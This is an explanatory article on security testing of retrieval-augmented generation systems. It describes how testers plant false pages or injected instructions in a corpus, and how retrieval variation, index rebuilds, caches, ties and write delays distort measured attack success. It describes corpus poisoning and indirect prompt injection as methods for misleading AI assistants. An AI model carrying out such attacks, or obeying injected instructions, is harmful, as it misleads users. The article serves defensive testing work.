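# Separating retrieval variation from generation variation when testing RAG systems for exploits

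## How a RAG system answers, and what an apparent exploit is

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a question by retrieving passages from a searchable collection of documents, called its corpus, and having a language model write an answer from them. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, introduced the technique in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field's security problems. A corpus that its owner can update at any time can help make up for the limits of the model's training data and reduce the plausible falsehoods that models sometimes produce.

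Anyone who can write to the corpus can try to steer the answers, so security testers plant documents in it and see how the system responds. A wrong answer may come from the planted document, a quirk of the search, an index or cache in an unexpected state, or chance in the model's output. The last three can also make a working attack fail in the one run that the tester looks at.

### One question, from corpus to answer

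Take a support assistant for an online shop. Its corpus is the shop's help pages, one of which states that customers can claim a refund within 30 days. A customer asks how long they have to claim a refund.

Before a question arrives, an indexing program splits each page into chunks, short passages that the system can retrieve separately. Chunk size is a compromise because, as Mu and colleagues note, long chunks can obscure the central point and short ones can break up the meaning. If a boundary falls between "customers can claim a refund" and "within 30 days", neither chunk contains the full rule. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. A vector database stores these vectors, called embeddings, and builds an index, a data structure for quickly finding the ones nearest to a given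 vector. The search is often approximate, to save time.

The retriever, the part that finds candidate passages, embeds the customer's question in the same way and looks for the closest chunks. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), whose *PoisonedRAG* supplied much of the vocabulary for attacks on these systems, write the score of a text $T_i$ for a question $Q$ as

$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i))$$

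where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and texts, and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The retriever keeps the $k$ best-scoring chunks, the "top-k". Some retrievers match words instead of vectors, and many current systems combine the two.

A reranker often comes next, a slower model that compares each candidate with the question in more detail and reorders the list. In the system that Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built for *Can It Reach the Generator?*, the retriever passed ten candidates to the reranker, which passed its top five to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. A passage ranked sixth therefore could not affect the answer.

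The context is the ordered list of passages that reach the generator in a given run. The system puts this list in a prompt with the question and some standing instructions, and the generator writes that the customer has 30 days. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), an application assembles this context at run time for each query. A customer who words the question differently may therefore get an answer based on different pages.

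In the notation of Zou and colleagues, the whole process is

$$A = \mathrm{LLM}(Q, \mathcal{E}(Q; D))$$

where $D$ is the corpus, $\mathcal{E}(Q; D)$ the set of retrieved texts and $A$ the answer. The formula is useful for locating trouble. Suppose that a tester asks the same question twice and gets two answers. The context may have differed between the runs although the tester, as far as they know, changed nothing: that is retrieval variation. If the context was the same and the answer still differed, the difference is generation variation, which arises in part because most systems choose the model's words with some randomness. It is also possible that $D$, or some other part of the system, is not what the tester believes it to be, because an index has not finished building or a cache still holds old results. Such a mismatch is a state fault.

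### Planting a fact and planting an instruction

Here, poisoning means that an attacker adds a document containing a false claim to the corpus, hoping the generator will use it as evidence. The attack changes only the corpus, not the model's weights.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions for the model in a document that the system will retrieve. The model may follow them because, as NIST explains, it receives data and instructions through the same channel. The attack is indirect because the instructions reach the model through the document, while the user types nothing unusual. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced the attack.

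The boundary between corpus poisoning and indirect prompt injection is partly a matter of convention. NIST classifies the poisoning of a RAG corpus as a form of indirect prompt injection, which it defines by the attacker's control over a resource that the system consults. A tester has reason to keep them separate, because a scan for hidden commands will not detect a page that merely states a wrong number.

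In both cases the tester works with a planted document and a target answer, which is the output the document is meant to cause. The attack success rate is the share of trials that produce the target answer. Zou and colleagues measured it over a set of target questions and reported 97% on the Natural Questions dataset, with five planted texts per question in a corpus of about 2.7 million clean ones. They also derived two conditions for a planted text to work. It must be retrieved, and it must then lead the generator to the target answer. A run has exposure when the planted document is in the context.

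A model that receives a planted document does not always give the attacker's target answer. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, re-ran the PoisonedRAG method with only one planted document per question. On Natural Questions, every search returned at least one planted document, but the four models tested gave the target answer for only 30% to 46% of the questions. Retrieval may still explain some of the failures, because the retrieval figure counts any planted document, including one written for a different question.

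An attack of this kind takes little effort on the open web. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his website ranking technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. He cited an invented contest in South Dakota and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the page's claims as fact, as he described in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

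### A refund page that says 90 days

A wrong answer about refunds can also arise without an attacker. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a customer who booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's support chatbot told the customer that they could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. It did not need to determine why the chatbot gave that answer, and the airline supplied no information about how the chatbot worked. Either an outdated document or the model alone could have produced the error.

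Suppose a tester adds a page to the shop's corpus that gives the refund period as 90 days, asks the customer's question and gets "90 days" in the reply. This run is an apparent exploit, meaning that it produced the target answer but no one has yet established the cause. To find the cause, the tester has to work out which part of the system must change for the reply to change. If removing only the planted page consistently returns the reply to 30 days, the page was the cause. If the reply stays at 90 days, the cause lies elsewhere, and a report that blames the page is a false positive. A false negative is a report that the system withstood an attack it is actually vulnerable to.

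A test can also misjudge whether a reply shows the target answer. *GuardRAG* (2026), which evaluates a defence against poisoning, counts an attack as successful if the reply contains the attacker's answer as a substring. If that answer is "90 days", the reply "One page mentions 90 days, but our policy allows 30" counts as a success for the attacker, while "You have three months" counts as a failure. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports both a string-match rate and a rate based on another language model's judgement of whether the reply endorses the target answer. A judge handles these two replies better, but judges also make mistakes. A practitioners' guide, *How should I approach evaluating my RAG system?*, recommends measuring a judge's error rates against human labels and correcting the results for them.

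### Four misreadings

**The planted page never reached the generator.** The tester's page came fourteenth in the search, and the context had room for only five. The tester gets the correct "30 days" and reports that the model resisted the attack, but the run contains no evidence of how the generator would have handled the page. To reach the generator, the page would have to rank in the top five, and a small rewording might be enough to get it there.

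Yin and colleagues measured how often a prompt injection pushes its own document out of the search results. They inserted injections into listings from an Amazon product-search corpus, re-indexed the corpus and ran the whole pipeline. Of the listings that had ranked tenth before the attack, about one in five dropped out of the ten candidates that the reranker receives, because the injected text had weakened their match with the query. The effect was strongest for an attack that adds a fixed instruction, which removed half of those listings when used against a word-matching retriever. This attack succeeded in 41% of cases when the researchers put the altered listing straight into a saved set of candidates, but in 12% when they ran a fresh search.

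Both figures are valid, but for different purposes. To learn how the generator treats a planted page, a tester can use a frozen context, which is saved and sent to the generator again without a new search. Finding out what a customer would see requires an end-to-end run, in which search, reranking and generation all take place afresh. It is a mistake to read the 12% as a property of the model. A fresh search does not always work against the attacker, since one of the seven attacks did better end to end than with the search frozen. The exact rates come from product search and a single 8-billion-parameter model that served as both reranker and generator, so they may not apply to a help desk.

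Germain's experiment can be misread in the same way. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Anthropic's Claude was the only chatbot that resisted. Claude may have retrieved the page and discounted it, or its search may never have returned the page. The reply alone isn't enough to tell which happened, which is a good reason to debug retrieval before generation, as *How should I approach evaluating my RAG system?* advises.

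**The answer comes from a cache.** Suppose the attack did work last week. The shop has since deleted the planted page, but the tester asks again today and still reads "90 days". The assistant keeps a cache of earlier answers and reuses them when the same question comes back, and nobody emptied it. The tester could wrongly conclude that the repair failed. Neither the retriever nor the generator ran today, so the fix is to delete one cache entry; replacing the model or cleaning the corpus again would not change the reply. This is a state fault, and it can also produce the opposite error, when a cached "30 days" from before the test hides a planted page that works.

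**The generator gave 90 days without the page.** A generator combines the retrieved passages with what it learned in training, and its training data probably included the refund policies of many other shops. The corpus may also hold a legitimate page about a 90-day warranty. If the logged context contains no planted page, the page cannot have supplied the number in that run, even if the reply matches the target answer. A fix would have to change the model, the prompt or the shop's own documents.

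Published success rates treat this case differently. Lu and colleagues count a success only if the reply gives the target answer after the planting and the system's clean answer did not. Zou and colleagues' formula has no such condition. The condition matters little when the target answer is absurd, because a model will hardly ever produce it without the planted document, but 90 days is an ordinary refund period. Checking a single clean answer is also unreliable when replies vary, because an assistant that says 90 days in one run out of ten with nothing planted will usually pass. A clean baseline, which repeats the same set of trials on the same system without the planted document, gives a rate to compare with.

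**One lucky run gets reported as a reliable exploit.** The tester asks twenty times, with the page in the context every time. One reply says 90 days, and the tester puts a screenshot of it in the report. Asking again could give a different result even if nothing in the system has changed. If the page works in only 5% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty is still $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

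OpenAI's safety bug bounty (OpenAI, 2026) accepts reports of third-party text hijacking an AI agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. Rarer failures can still be harmful even though they fall outside this rule. An assistant that answers 10,000 refund questions a month and gives the wrong deadline in 5% of them misinforms about 500 customers. The shop can judge that risk from a report that states the failure rate and the number of trials, but not from the screenshot alone.

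## Why the same query can retrieve different documents

Suppose the planted refund page ranks fifth in the search results, the last position that fits in the context. An hour later the tester repeats the question and the page ranks sixth, so the generator never receives it, even though nobody has edited the corpus. If a language model writes the search queries, the queries may have changed. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta (2026) traced a fifth of the differences between runs to a varying number of searches. But the results can also change when the query text is identical.

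### Query vectors that change between calls

The retriever first embeds the question, and the same question may produce different vectors. In *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes sending one short text to the company's text-embedding-3-small model twice in a row. About a quarter of the time, the two vectors were 0.2518 apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.968. This is one user's report about one text, but the two figures are consistent, because vectors of length 1 with cosine $c$ lie $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, which is about 0.25 here. Another user in the thread measured the similarity between a question and a paragraph 100 times and found that it varied only between 0.824468 and 0.824574.

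The usual explanation for such differences is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. An embedding model performs many additions, and a GPU may group them differently when it processes more texts at once. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* that batch size affects low-precision vectors even when the input is identical.

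Repeated embedding calls on the same equipment can return identical vectors. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang and Tallent, 2025) introduced ReproRAG, an open-source framework for measuring how repeatable retrieval is, and tested three embedding models in eight configurations each. Each configuration was run five times and produced the same vectors every time. Turning off the software's options for deterministic calculation made no difference.

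The number format did affect the vectors. FP32, the usual format, stores each number in 32 bits, while FP16 and BF16 use 16 to save memory. The FP16 vectors differed from the FP32 vectors by 0.000574, and the BF16 vectors, which keep fewer significant digits, differed by 0.00631.

Changing the hardware can also change which documents a query retrieves. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes re-running a document-assessment system on a different GPU model with the same software and settings. Every set of embeddings changed, and so did the retrieved passages and prompts for 126 of 776 items. Some of these changes may have come from the system's text recognition, which also gave different output for 10 of 43 documents. A run eleven days later, on another machine with the new GPU model, reproduced the new results exactly. *Valori*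 (2025) reports that the same code produced different vectors on a Windows PC and a MacBook.

The distance of 0.25 in the forum report is forty times the shift from FP32 to BF16, so rounding on this scale is a poor explanation for it. The thread does not establish the cause.

### How large a score gap is safe

Whether a shifted query vector changes the results depends on how close the scores are. Let $q$ be the query vector, and let $d_k$ and $d_{k+1}$ be the document vectors at ranks $k$ and $k+1$. All three have length 1, so the cosine score is simply the dot product. The gap between the two scores is $g = q \cdot (d_k - d_{k+1})$. If the query vector shifts by $e$, the gap becomes

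$$g' = g + e \cdot (d_k - d_{k+1}) \;\geq\; g - \|e\|\,\|d_k - d_{k+1}\| \;\geq\; g - 2\|e\|$$

The first inequality holds because a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the second because two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. If the gap is larger than $2\|e\|$, the two documents cannot swap places. When $k$ is the number of documents the retriever returns, the set of returned documents cannot change either, because every document in it scores higher than every document outside it by at least the same gap.

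| Source of the shift | Size of the shift | Gap that rules out a swap |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 to FP16 (ReproRAG) | 0.000574 | above 0.00115 |
| FP32 to BF16 (ReproRAG) | 0.00631 | above 0.0126 |
| Two calls in the forum user's report | 0.2518 | above 0.504 |

Suppose the planted page ranks fifth with a score of 0.812 and the next page scores 0.806. A score change of the size that Wang and Tallent measured for FP16 cannot swap them, because the gap of 0.006 is about five times the limit. The bound does not rule out a swap for BF16. In practice, it does not rule one out for the forum user's shift either, because neighbouring results will hardly ever be half a point apart.

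The bound describes the worst case, in which the two document vectors point in opposite directions. Pages that answer the same question are usually much more alike. If their vectors have a cosine of 0.9, they are only 0.447 apart, and any gap above 0.0028 is enough to preserve their order under the BF16 shift, so the planted page would keep its rank. However, this calculation assumes that only the query vector moves. Re-embedding the whole corpus in the new format also moves the document vectors, and if every vector shifts by up to $\|e\|$, the worst-case limit doubles to $4\|e\|$.

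### Indexes that score only part of the corpus

The bound also applies only if the retriever scores every document. An approximate index compares the query with only some of the vectors, so the planted page can be missing from the results even though its score would put it in the top five.

*Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) introduced HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), a widely used approximate index. It is a graph in which each vector links to some of its near neighbours. A random selection of the vectors also appears in upper layers, where the links cover longer distances. A search starts at a fixed point in the top layer and follows links toward the query until none leads closer, then drops to the next layer and continues from there. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates so far and explores their neighbours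 until no remaining candidate can improve the list. A longer list, set by a parameter usually named efSearch, finds more of the true nearest neighbours but takes more time.

Chance enters while the index is being built. Each new vector gets a random top layer

$$l = \lfloor -\ln(u)\, m_L \rfloor$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $m_L$ is a constant. The probability of reaching layer $j$ or higher is $e^{-j/m_L}$, so each layer holds, on average, a fixed fraction of the one below. The new vector then searches the existing graph for neighbours to link to. Its links therefore depend on the random layers and on which vectors are already there.

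Most programs insert many vectors in parallel to save time. Whether one vector can link to another may then depend on which thread finishes first, so two builds can differ even with the same random numbers. *ParlayANN* (2023) presents a method that avoids this by inserting vectors in batches. Every vector in a batch searches the graph as it stood after the previous batch, and a fixed procedure then merges the new links. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (Martinico, Nardini and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method. Two of its builds with the same seed (the number that starts the random generator) on the same kind of machine give byte-identical indexes.

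Insertion order can matter more than Malkov and Yashunin expected when they wrote that it "slightly" alters performance. *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (Elliott and Clark, 2024) compared indexes by recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that a search returns. For one embedding model, sorting the data by a geometric property and then reversing the order changed recall by 12.8 percentage points. That ordering would not happen by accident, but a fashion catalogue could realistically be added one product category at a time, and in that case the order of the categories changed recall by up to 7.7 points.

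Martinico and colleagues found a similar effect with vectors for 8.8 million text passages. They used hnswlib, an HNSW library that inserts vectors in the order the user supplies. Shuffling the passages before inserting them raised the share of the true top ten that the search found by 1.98 percentage points on average. The gain was 3.71 points with an efSearch of 25 and 0.83 points with 520. The text collection keeps passages from the same document together, so consecutive vectors are alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.478 against 0.184 for random pairs. On a collection of image features, where consecutive vectors are no more alike than random pairs, shuffling added only 0.12 points.

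A help centre is probably organised like the text collection, with all the refund pages in one folder and all the delivery pages in another. A tester who adds a page to a finished index inserts it last, rather than with pages on the same topic. If the shop later rebuilds the index from its folders, the page goes in at a different point in the order and may get different links.

Rebuilding an IVF (inverted file) index can also change which documents a query retrieves. The index divides its vectors into clusters with k-means, which starts from initial cluster centres and repeatedly moves each centre to the average of the vectors nearest to it. A search compares the query with the centres and scans only the closest clusters. The starting centres are usually random, so another build can draw the cluster boundaries elsewhere. A planted page near a boundary may therefore be in a cluster that the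 search scans in one build, but in a different cluster that it skips in the next.

### Repeating a search and rebuilding an index

Wang and Tallent nevertheless found no variation in their test of indexes. They computed the embeddings once, saved them and fixed the random seeds. In each of five runs, they built a new index from the saved embeddings with FAISS, a vector-search library from Meta, and sent it the same queries. HNSW, IVF and every other index type they tried returned the same documents in the same order all five times. Searching on a GPU gave the same result, as did dividing the index among four machines. They conclude that approximate search is not a primary source of randomness between runs.

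*Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers* (Lin, 2024) found differences between HNSW indexes built from the same documents. Lin used Lucene, the search library underneath Elasticsearch, to build five indexes for each of several test collections, with 16 threads. He compared them with exact search by nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. On BioASQ, a collection of 14.9 million biomedical documents, exact search scored 0.415, and the five HNSW indexes scored between 0.011 and 0.020 lower.

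On five collections of 171,000 to 595,000 documents, the average loss was at most 0.001. A collection of 5.4 million documents showed no loss, so size was not the only factor. Individual builds can still differ when the average loss is small. On TREC-NEWS, with about 595,000 documents, one build scored 0.007 below exact search and another 0.004 above it.

The two studies are compatible because they built their indexes under different conditions. Wang and Tallent rebuilt theirs with fixed seeds and a fixed number of threads. Lin let Lucene build the index in parallel and merge its parts by the default procedure. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* found both outcomes in hnswlib, which at its default search depth was reproducible only when a single thread inserted the vectors in a fixed order. Rebuilding Elasticsearch's default vector index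 from the same data changed the results for 3 of 33 queries.

Neither study tests the simplest case, sending the same query vector to the same finished index more than once. Standard HNSW search makes no random choices, so it should return the same list each time. Indexes too large for memory can be an exception, because the order in which a disk returns data may affect which candidates the search checks. *RaBitQ-SSD* (2026) reports eight runs of 10,000 queries on such an index. In the more consistent of its two search modes, the top ten results changed for only five queries.

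A tester should therefore decide whether to repeat searches on one index or rebuild the index between trials, depending on what the test is meant to measure. Two customers who ask about refunds on the same afternoon normally search the same index, so rebuilding it between trials would exaggerate how much their results differ. But if the shop rebuilds its index every night, a hundred searches on Monday's index still test only one graph, and the planted page might be unreachable in that graph but easy to reach in Tuesday's.

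Rebuilding an index can change which documents are retrieved even from a small corpus. *ContextNest* (2026) tested 50 queries on 1,060 documents, repeating each query 20 times and rebuilding the HNSW index in shuffled order every five repetitions. The set of three retrieved documents changed for 40 of the queries. The setup made such changes likely, because the documents were built from ten templates and closely resembled one another, and efSearch was only 4. The lowest fixed default in Elliott and Clark's survey of vector databases is 10, although some systems set efSearch to the number of results requested, which would be 3 here. The experiment was also used to promote a rival method of selecting documents. It is evidence that rebuilds can change the results of most queries under poor settings, but it gives little idea of how often they do so in ordinary use.

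### New documents push old ones out

Wang and Tallent found that retrieval results changed when they enlarged the corpus. They indexed about 7,920 documents and recorded the top 50 results for each of 100 queries. Then they added about 1,980 documents to the same index and repeated the queries. On average, 79% to 81% of the original results were still in the top 50, depending on the type of index. They rank this kind of insertion among the most significant sources of variation.

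Competition from the new documents explains the 80% overlap. After the addition, the old documents made up 7,920 of 9,900, or 80%. If the new documents match the queries as well as the old ones do, they will take about a fifth of the places. An old document keeps its score when others arrive, so it can only move down the list, and even an exact search would lose about 20% of its original results. The spread between queries is also consistent with chance, which alone would give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 50}$, or about 0.06. For HNSW, the overlap ranged from 0.64 to 0.92.

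Planting a page has the same effect on a small scale. When the planted page enters a full context, it pushes another page out. If that page contained the 30-day rule, the reply may change because the correct rule is missing, and the tester could overestimate the planted text's effect.

### Tied scores

Two chunks can have the same score, for example because two help pages contain the same paragraph. The retriever then needs another rule to order them. By default, Lucene uses an internal document number assigned during indexing. In *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, Lin and Yang (2018) showed that these numbers change from build to build when several threads add documents at once. They built five indexes for each of seven collections and compared their search quality. The differences were usually in the fourth decimal place and sometimes in the third.

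Breaking ties by a permanent identifier, such as the page's name, makes the order repeatable. In Lin and Yang's tests, this slowed simple searches of web collections by about 20%.

Low precision creates additional ties. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0039 apart, so scores of 0.812 and 0.813 both become 0.8125. Yang and colleagues measured how much nDCG@10 could change from reordering only the tied documents. With scores in BF16, the range was 1.90 and 4.62 points out of 100 for two embedding models, and 25.59 points for one reranker. Computing the final score in FP32 and leaving the rest of the calculation in BF16 reduced the range to zero for both embedding models and to 1.13 points for the reranker. This fix adds almost no computation.

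Most ties are harmless to a security test. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes ties anywhere in the candidate list from those that cross the top-five or top-ten cutoff. Suppose the top five pages are added to the context. If the planted page ties with another for second place, both are included and only their order is uncertain. If it ties with another for fifth place, the tie-breaking rule determines whether it is included at all.

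### Replicas and time limits

A busy service may keep several copies of its index, called replicas, and send each query to whichever is available. If the replicas built their graphs separately, each may return a consistent list that differs from the others', so a tester would see the results alternate between a few fixed lists. Small random shifts in the query vector would not normally produce this pattern, so logging which replica answered each query is worthwhile. A replica may also not have received the planted page yet, in which case the difference is a state fault.

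Word-matching search can vary between replicas too. A common scoring formula, BM25, gives more weight to words that are rare in the index. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* reports that Elasticsearch's BM25 ranking changed after someone added and then deleted a document, because the index retains deleted documents for a time. Two replicas that purge deleted documents at different times could therefore score the same page differently. A tester who repeatedly plants and removes pages adds to this effect.

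Spreading an index over several machines does not by itself make the results unstable. In Wang and Tallent's four-machine test, the system collected candidates from every machine before choosing the best ones. A production system may not wait for every machine. Vectara's *Is Your RAG Consistent?*, a blog post from a company that sells RAG software, warns that a database with a time limit may return only partial results. If the machine that holds the planted page responds too slowly, the page will be missing from the list however well it matches the question. This would happen mostly under heavy load, so an attack that works at night could seem to fail at midday. Vectara gives no figures for how often searches are cut short.

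### Comparing two result lists

Studies of repeatability summarise the difference between two lists in several ways. Suppose three runs return these pages, where P is the planted page:

- Run 1: A, B, C, D, P
- Run 2: A, B, C, D, E
- Run 3: B, F, A, P, G

Jaccard similarity is the number of pages that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. Runs 1 and 2 share four of the six distinct pages they retrieved, which gives 0.67. Wang and Tallent's overlap figure divides by the length of one list instead, so the same two runs have an overlap of 0.80. Neither measure accounts for page order.

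Kendall's tau compares only the order of the shared pages. It subtracts the number of pairs in opposite order from the number in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs. Runs 1 and 3 share A, B and P. Only the pair A and B has changed order, so tau is $(2-1)/3$, or 0.33. Tau was exactly 1.000 when Wang and Tallent enlarged their corpus, as expected, because the old documents had kept their scores.

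Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top of the list. Let $A_d$ be the share of pages that two lists have in common within their first $d$ places. The full definition continues to unlimited depth, but for lists of five one can use the weighted average

$$\mathrm{RBO}_5 = \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{5} p^{\,d-1} A_d}{\sum_{d=1}^{5} p^{\,d-1}}$$

where $p$ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller $p$ puts more weight on the first places. The table uses $p = 0.8$.

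| Compared with run 1 | Jaccard | Kendall's tau | RBO | Planted page in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.98 | no |
| Run 3 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.40 | yes |

Run 2 is closer to run 1 by all three measures, but it has lost the planted page. Run 3 looks very different from run 1 but still includes that page. Pages ranked near the cutoff for the context are the most likely to change, so a system could retrieve 95% of the same pages every time and still drop the planted page in half of the runs. The tester should therefore record for every run whether the planted page was in the context and at what rank. The list measures can show whether the search as a whole is unstable.

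Averages over many queries hide similar differences. *Towards Robustness* (2025) compares several vector indexes inside RAG systems and finds that indexes with about the same average recall can lead to different answer accuracy. At comparable recall, cluster-based indexes such as IVF did better than graph-based ones such as HNSW. An index that misses one document in ten for every question can have the same average recall as one that finds everything for most questions and almost nothing for a few. If the refund question is among those few, a good average doesn't show whether the planted page can reach the generator.

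### Exact search as a control

Exact (flat) search compares the query with every vector in the corpus. It uses no graph, clusters or random starting points, so the index doesn't cause variation. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, exact retrieval returned the same results in every rebuild, including rebuilds that changed the approximate indexes.

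To use exact search as a control, the tester saves the query vector and document vectors from a run and searches them exactly. If the planted page is fifth in the exact results but missing from the HNSW results, the index failed to find it. A larger efSearch or a rebuild may bring it back, so the run is weak evidence that the page is harmless. If the page is fourteenth in the exact results too, its text does not match the question closely enough. The exact scores also give the gap between the page and the cut-off, which the bound requires.

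Even with exact search, results can vary because a new call to the embedding model returns a different query vector or because tied documents have no fixed order. Repeating the exact search, first with the saved query vector and then with newly computed ones, shows whether the embedding call is responsible.

Exact search adds little delay for a corpus the size of a help centre. Lin found negligible differences in speed between flat (exact) and HNSW (approximate) indexes below 100,000 documents, and sees no compelling reason to use HNSW below a million. On BioASQ, a much larger corpus, exact search handled 2.6 queries per second and HNSW handled 56. A service with a corpus that large will probably keep its approximate index, so the tester still needs end-to-end runs on that index to learn how often customers would be exposed to the planted page.

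## Indexes that are not ready when the test begins

Even an exact search can return only documents that the database has made searchable, and a database may confirm an upload before the document is searchable. If a tester uploads the planted refund page and asks the customer's question a second later, the search may miss the page.

### From an accepted write to a searchable page

According to its documentation, the hosted vector database Pinecone appends each request to add, change or delete data to a log, gives it a sequence number and returns the code "200 OK". The data are then safe from loss but not yet searchable. In the background, a program called the index builder copies them from the log into a memtable, a structure in memory that every query checks. They become searchable at that point, and the index builder later moves them into indexed files. According to a Pinecone overview,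 the delay is usually a few seconds, and the index builder takes up to 10,000 records from the log at a time.

Qdrant, another vector database, replies to a write by default with the status "acknowledged", which confirms only that it has received the data. Its documentation page *Points* warns that the write may still fail. With the option `wait=true`, Qdrant replies after the operation has finished, with the status "completed". A test script that accepts "acknowledged" as success could therefore spend a whole session testing a page that never entered the collection.

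A page can be searchable before the database has indexed it. According to *When More Cores Hurts* (2026), a benchmark of vector databases, Milvus and Qdrant keep new vectors in unindexed segments, which they scan exhaustively, while Weaviate inserts new vectors into its HNSW graph as queries run. In Milvus and Qdrant, a planted page may therefore be easiest to find just after it arrives. Once background indexing adds it to an approximate index, some searches may miss it, so an attack that worked earlier could fail even though the corpus has not changed.

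### Eventual consistency and its settings

If the database keeps several replicas, each has to apply the write. *Understanding Consistency Level in the Milvus Vector Database* (Xie and Li, 2022) defines eventual consistency to mean that all replicas reach the same state at some point after writes stop, but it sets no time limit.

Pinecone is eventually consistent, but clients can use its log sequence numbers (LSNs) to check whether a write has taken effect. According to Pinecone's *Check data freshness*, the response to a write contains that write's LSN, and the response to a query contains the highest LSN reflected in the results. If the write that adds the planted page has LSN 4, a query that returns LSN 3 ran too early, while one that returns 4 or higher searched an index that had applied the write.

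Elasticsearch collects new documents in a memory buffer. A refresh writes them to a new segment and opens it for searching. By default this happens every second, but only on indexes that have received a search in the last 30 seconds, according to Elastic's *Near real-time search*. OpenSearch, a fork of Elasticsearch, has the same default. If nobody is querying a test index, waiting may therefore not trigger a refresh.

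The safer method is to add `refresh=wait_for` to the write, which delays the reply until a refresh has made the change visible. Elastic's *Refresh an index* recommends this for any workflow that stores a document and then searches for it. The option also works for deletions. *The refresh parameter*, also from Elastic, gives a default refresh interval of five seconds for the company's serverless product. It adds that if an operator has turned off automatic refreshes, a `wait_for` request waits until something else triggers one.

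In Milvus, the user can choose how fresh the data must be for each search. Every search has a guarantee timestamp $T_g$, and every machine that answers searches keeps a service time $T_s$, the point up to which it has received all data. If $T_s$ is behind $T_g$, the search waits for it to catch up. Zilliz's *Consistency Level*, from the company that runs a managed version of Milvus, describes four levels:

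| Level | Guarantee timestamp | Writes that the search must include |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The latest timestamp | All earlier writes |
| Session | The client's own latest write | That client's writes |
| Bounded (the default) | Somewhat before the latest timestamp | All but the most recent |
| Eventually | A very small value, such as 1 | No particular recent write |

The default tolerance for Bounded is five seconds, according to Zilliz's *ConsistencyLevel*.

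The actual delay can be much shorter. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured it on a single Milvus machine by hiding documents and searching until they disappeared. With Strong or Session consistency, no completed search returned a hidden document. With Bounded or Eventually, hidden documents stayed retrievable for a median of about 0.3 seconds, with a 95th percentile of up to 0.43 seconds. This was one run on a collection of 200 items, so a busy cluster could well be slower.

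The Session level can mislead a tester whose own script uploads the planted page. The script finds the page immediately, but the shop's assistant connects as a different client and is not guaranteed to find it. The same thing can happen in LanceDB, where a client that writes to a remote table sees its own changes in later reads. For changes by others, LanceDB's *Consistency* describes the `read_consistency_interval` setting. At zero, every read checks for updates, while at ten seconds, a read checks only if ten seconds have passed since the last check. By default it is unset, and a program reading a local table never checks automatically. An assistant that opened the table before the tester planted the page could keep missing the page until someone restarts the assistant or refreshes its view.

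Xie and Li recommend the Strong level for functional testing. It suits a tester who wants to know what happens once the page is searchable, but Milvus sets the level per search, so a tester's Strong search doesn't show what an assistant that uses Bounded would retrieve. Sometimes the test should also measure the delay. Xu and colleagues propose a system that makes new documents searchable at once and hides them after a deadline unless a check has approved them. If the deadline is one second, a delay of 0.43 seconds in hiding a document extends its exposure by more than 40%. A test at the Strong level would miss this extra exposure.

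### What an unready index does to the results

Suppose the tester asks the refund question twenty times, once every half second, and the planted page becomes searchable after four seconds. The first eight runs cannot retrieve it. If the attack succeeds in half of the remaining twelve, the tester counts six successes and reports a rate of 30% instead of 50%. A faster script could finish all twenty runs before the page became searchable and report a success rate of 0%, even though none of the runs could have retrieved the page.

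A delayed deletion, like a stale cache, can make a successful repair seem to fail. If the tester repeats the question right after the shop removes the planted page, the search may still use the index from before the deletion. The same delay can contaminate a clean baseline that starts too soon after a deletion. Its first runs still retrieve the planted page, so the assistant seems to say "90 days" even without the planted page, and the attack looks weaker than it is.

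An update can also stop halfway. CocoIndex's *Data Consistency in Indexing Pipelines*, an engineering post by a maker of indexing software, describes a crash in which a document's new chunks have reached the index but one of its old chunks is still there. Suppose the shop has just changed its refund page from 90 days to 30. After such a crash, the corpus contains a chunk with each number. The assistant may answer "90 days" from the shop's own outdated text, which is easy to mistake for a successful attack. Waiting does not help, because the old chunk stays until the indexing program runs again and removes it. If the program no longer has a record of the chunk, later runs won't remove it either.

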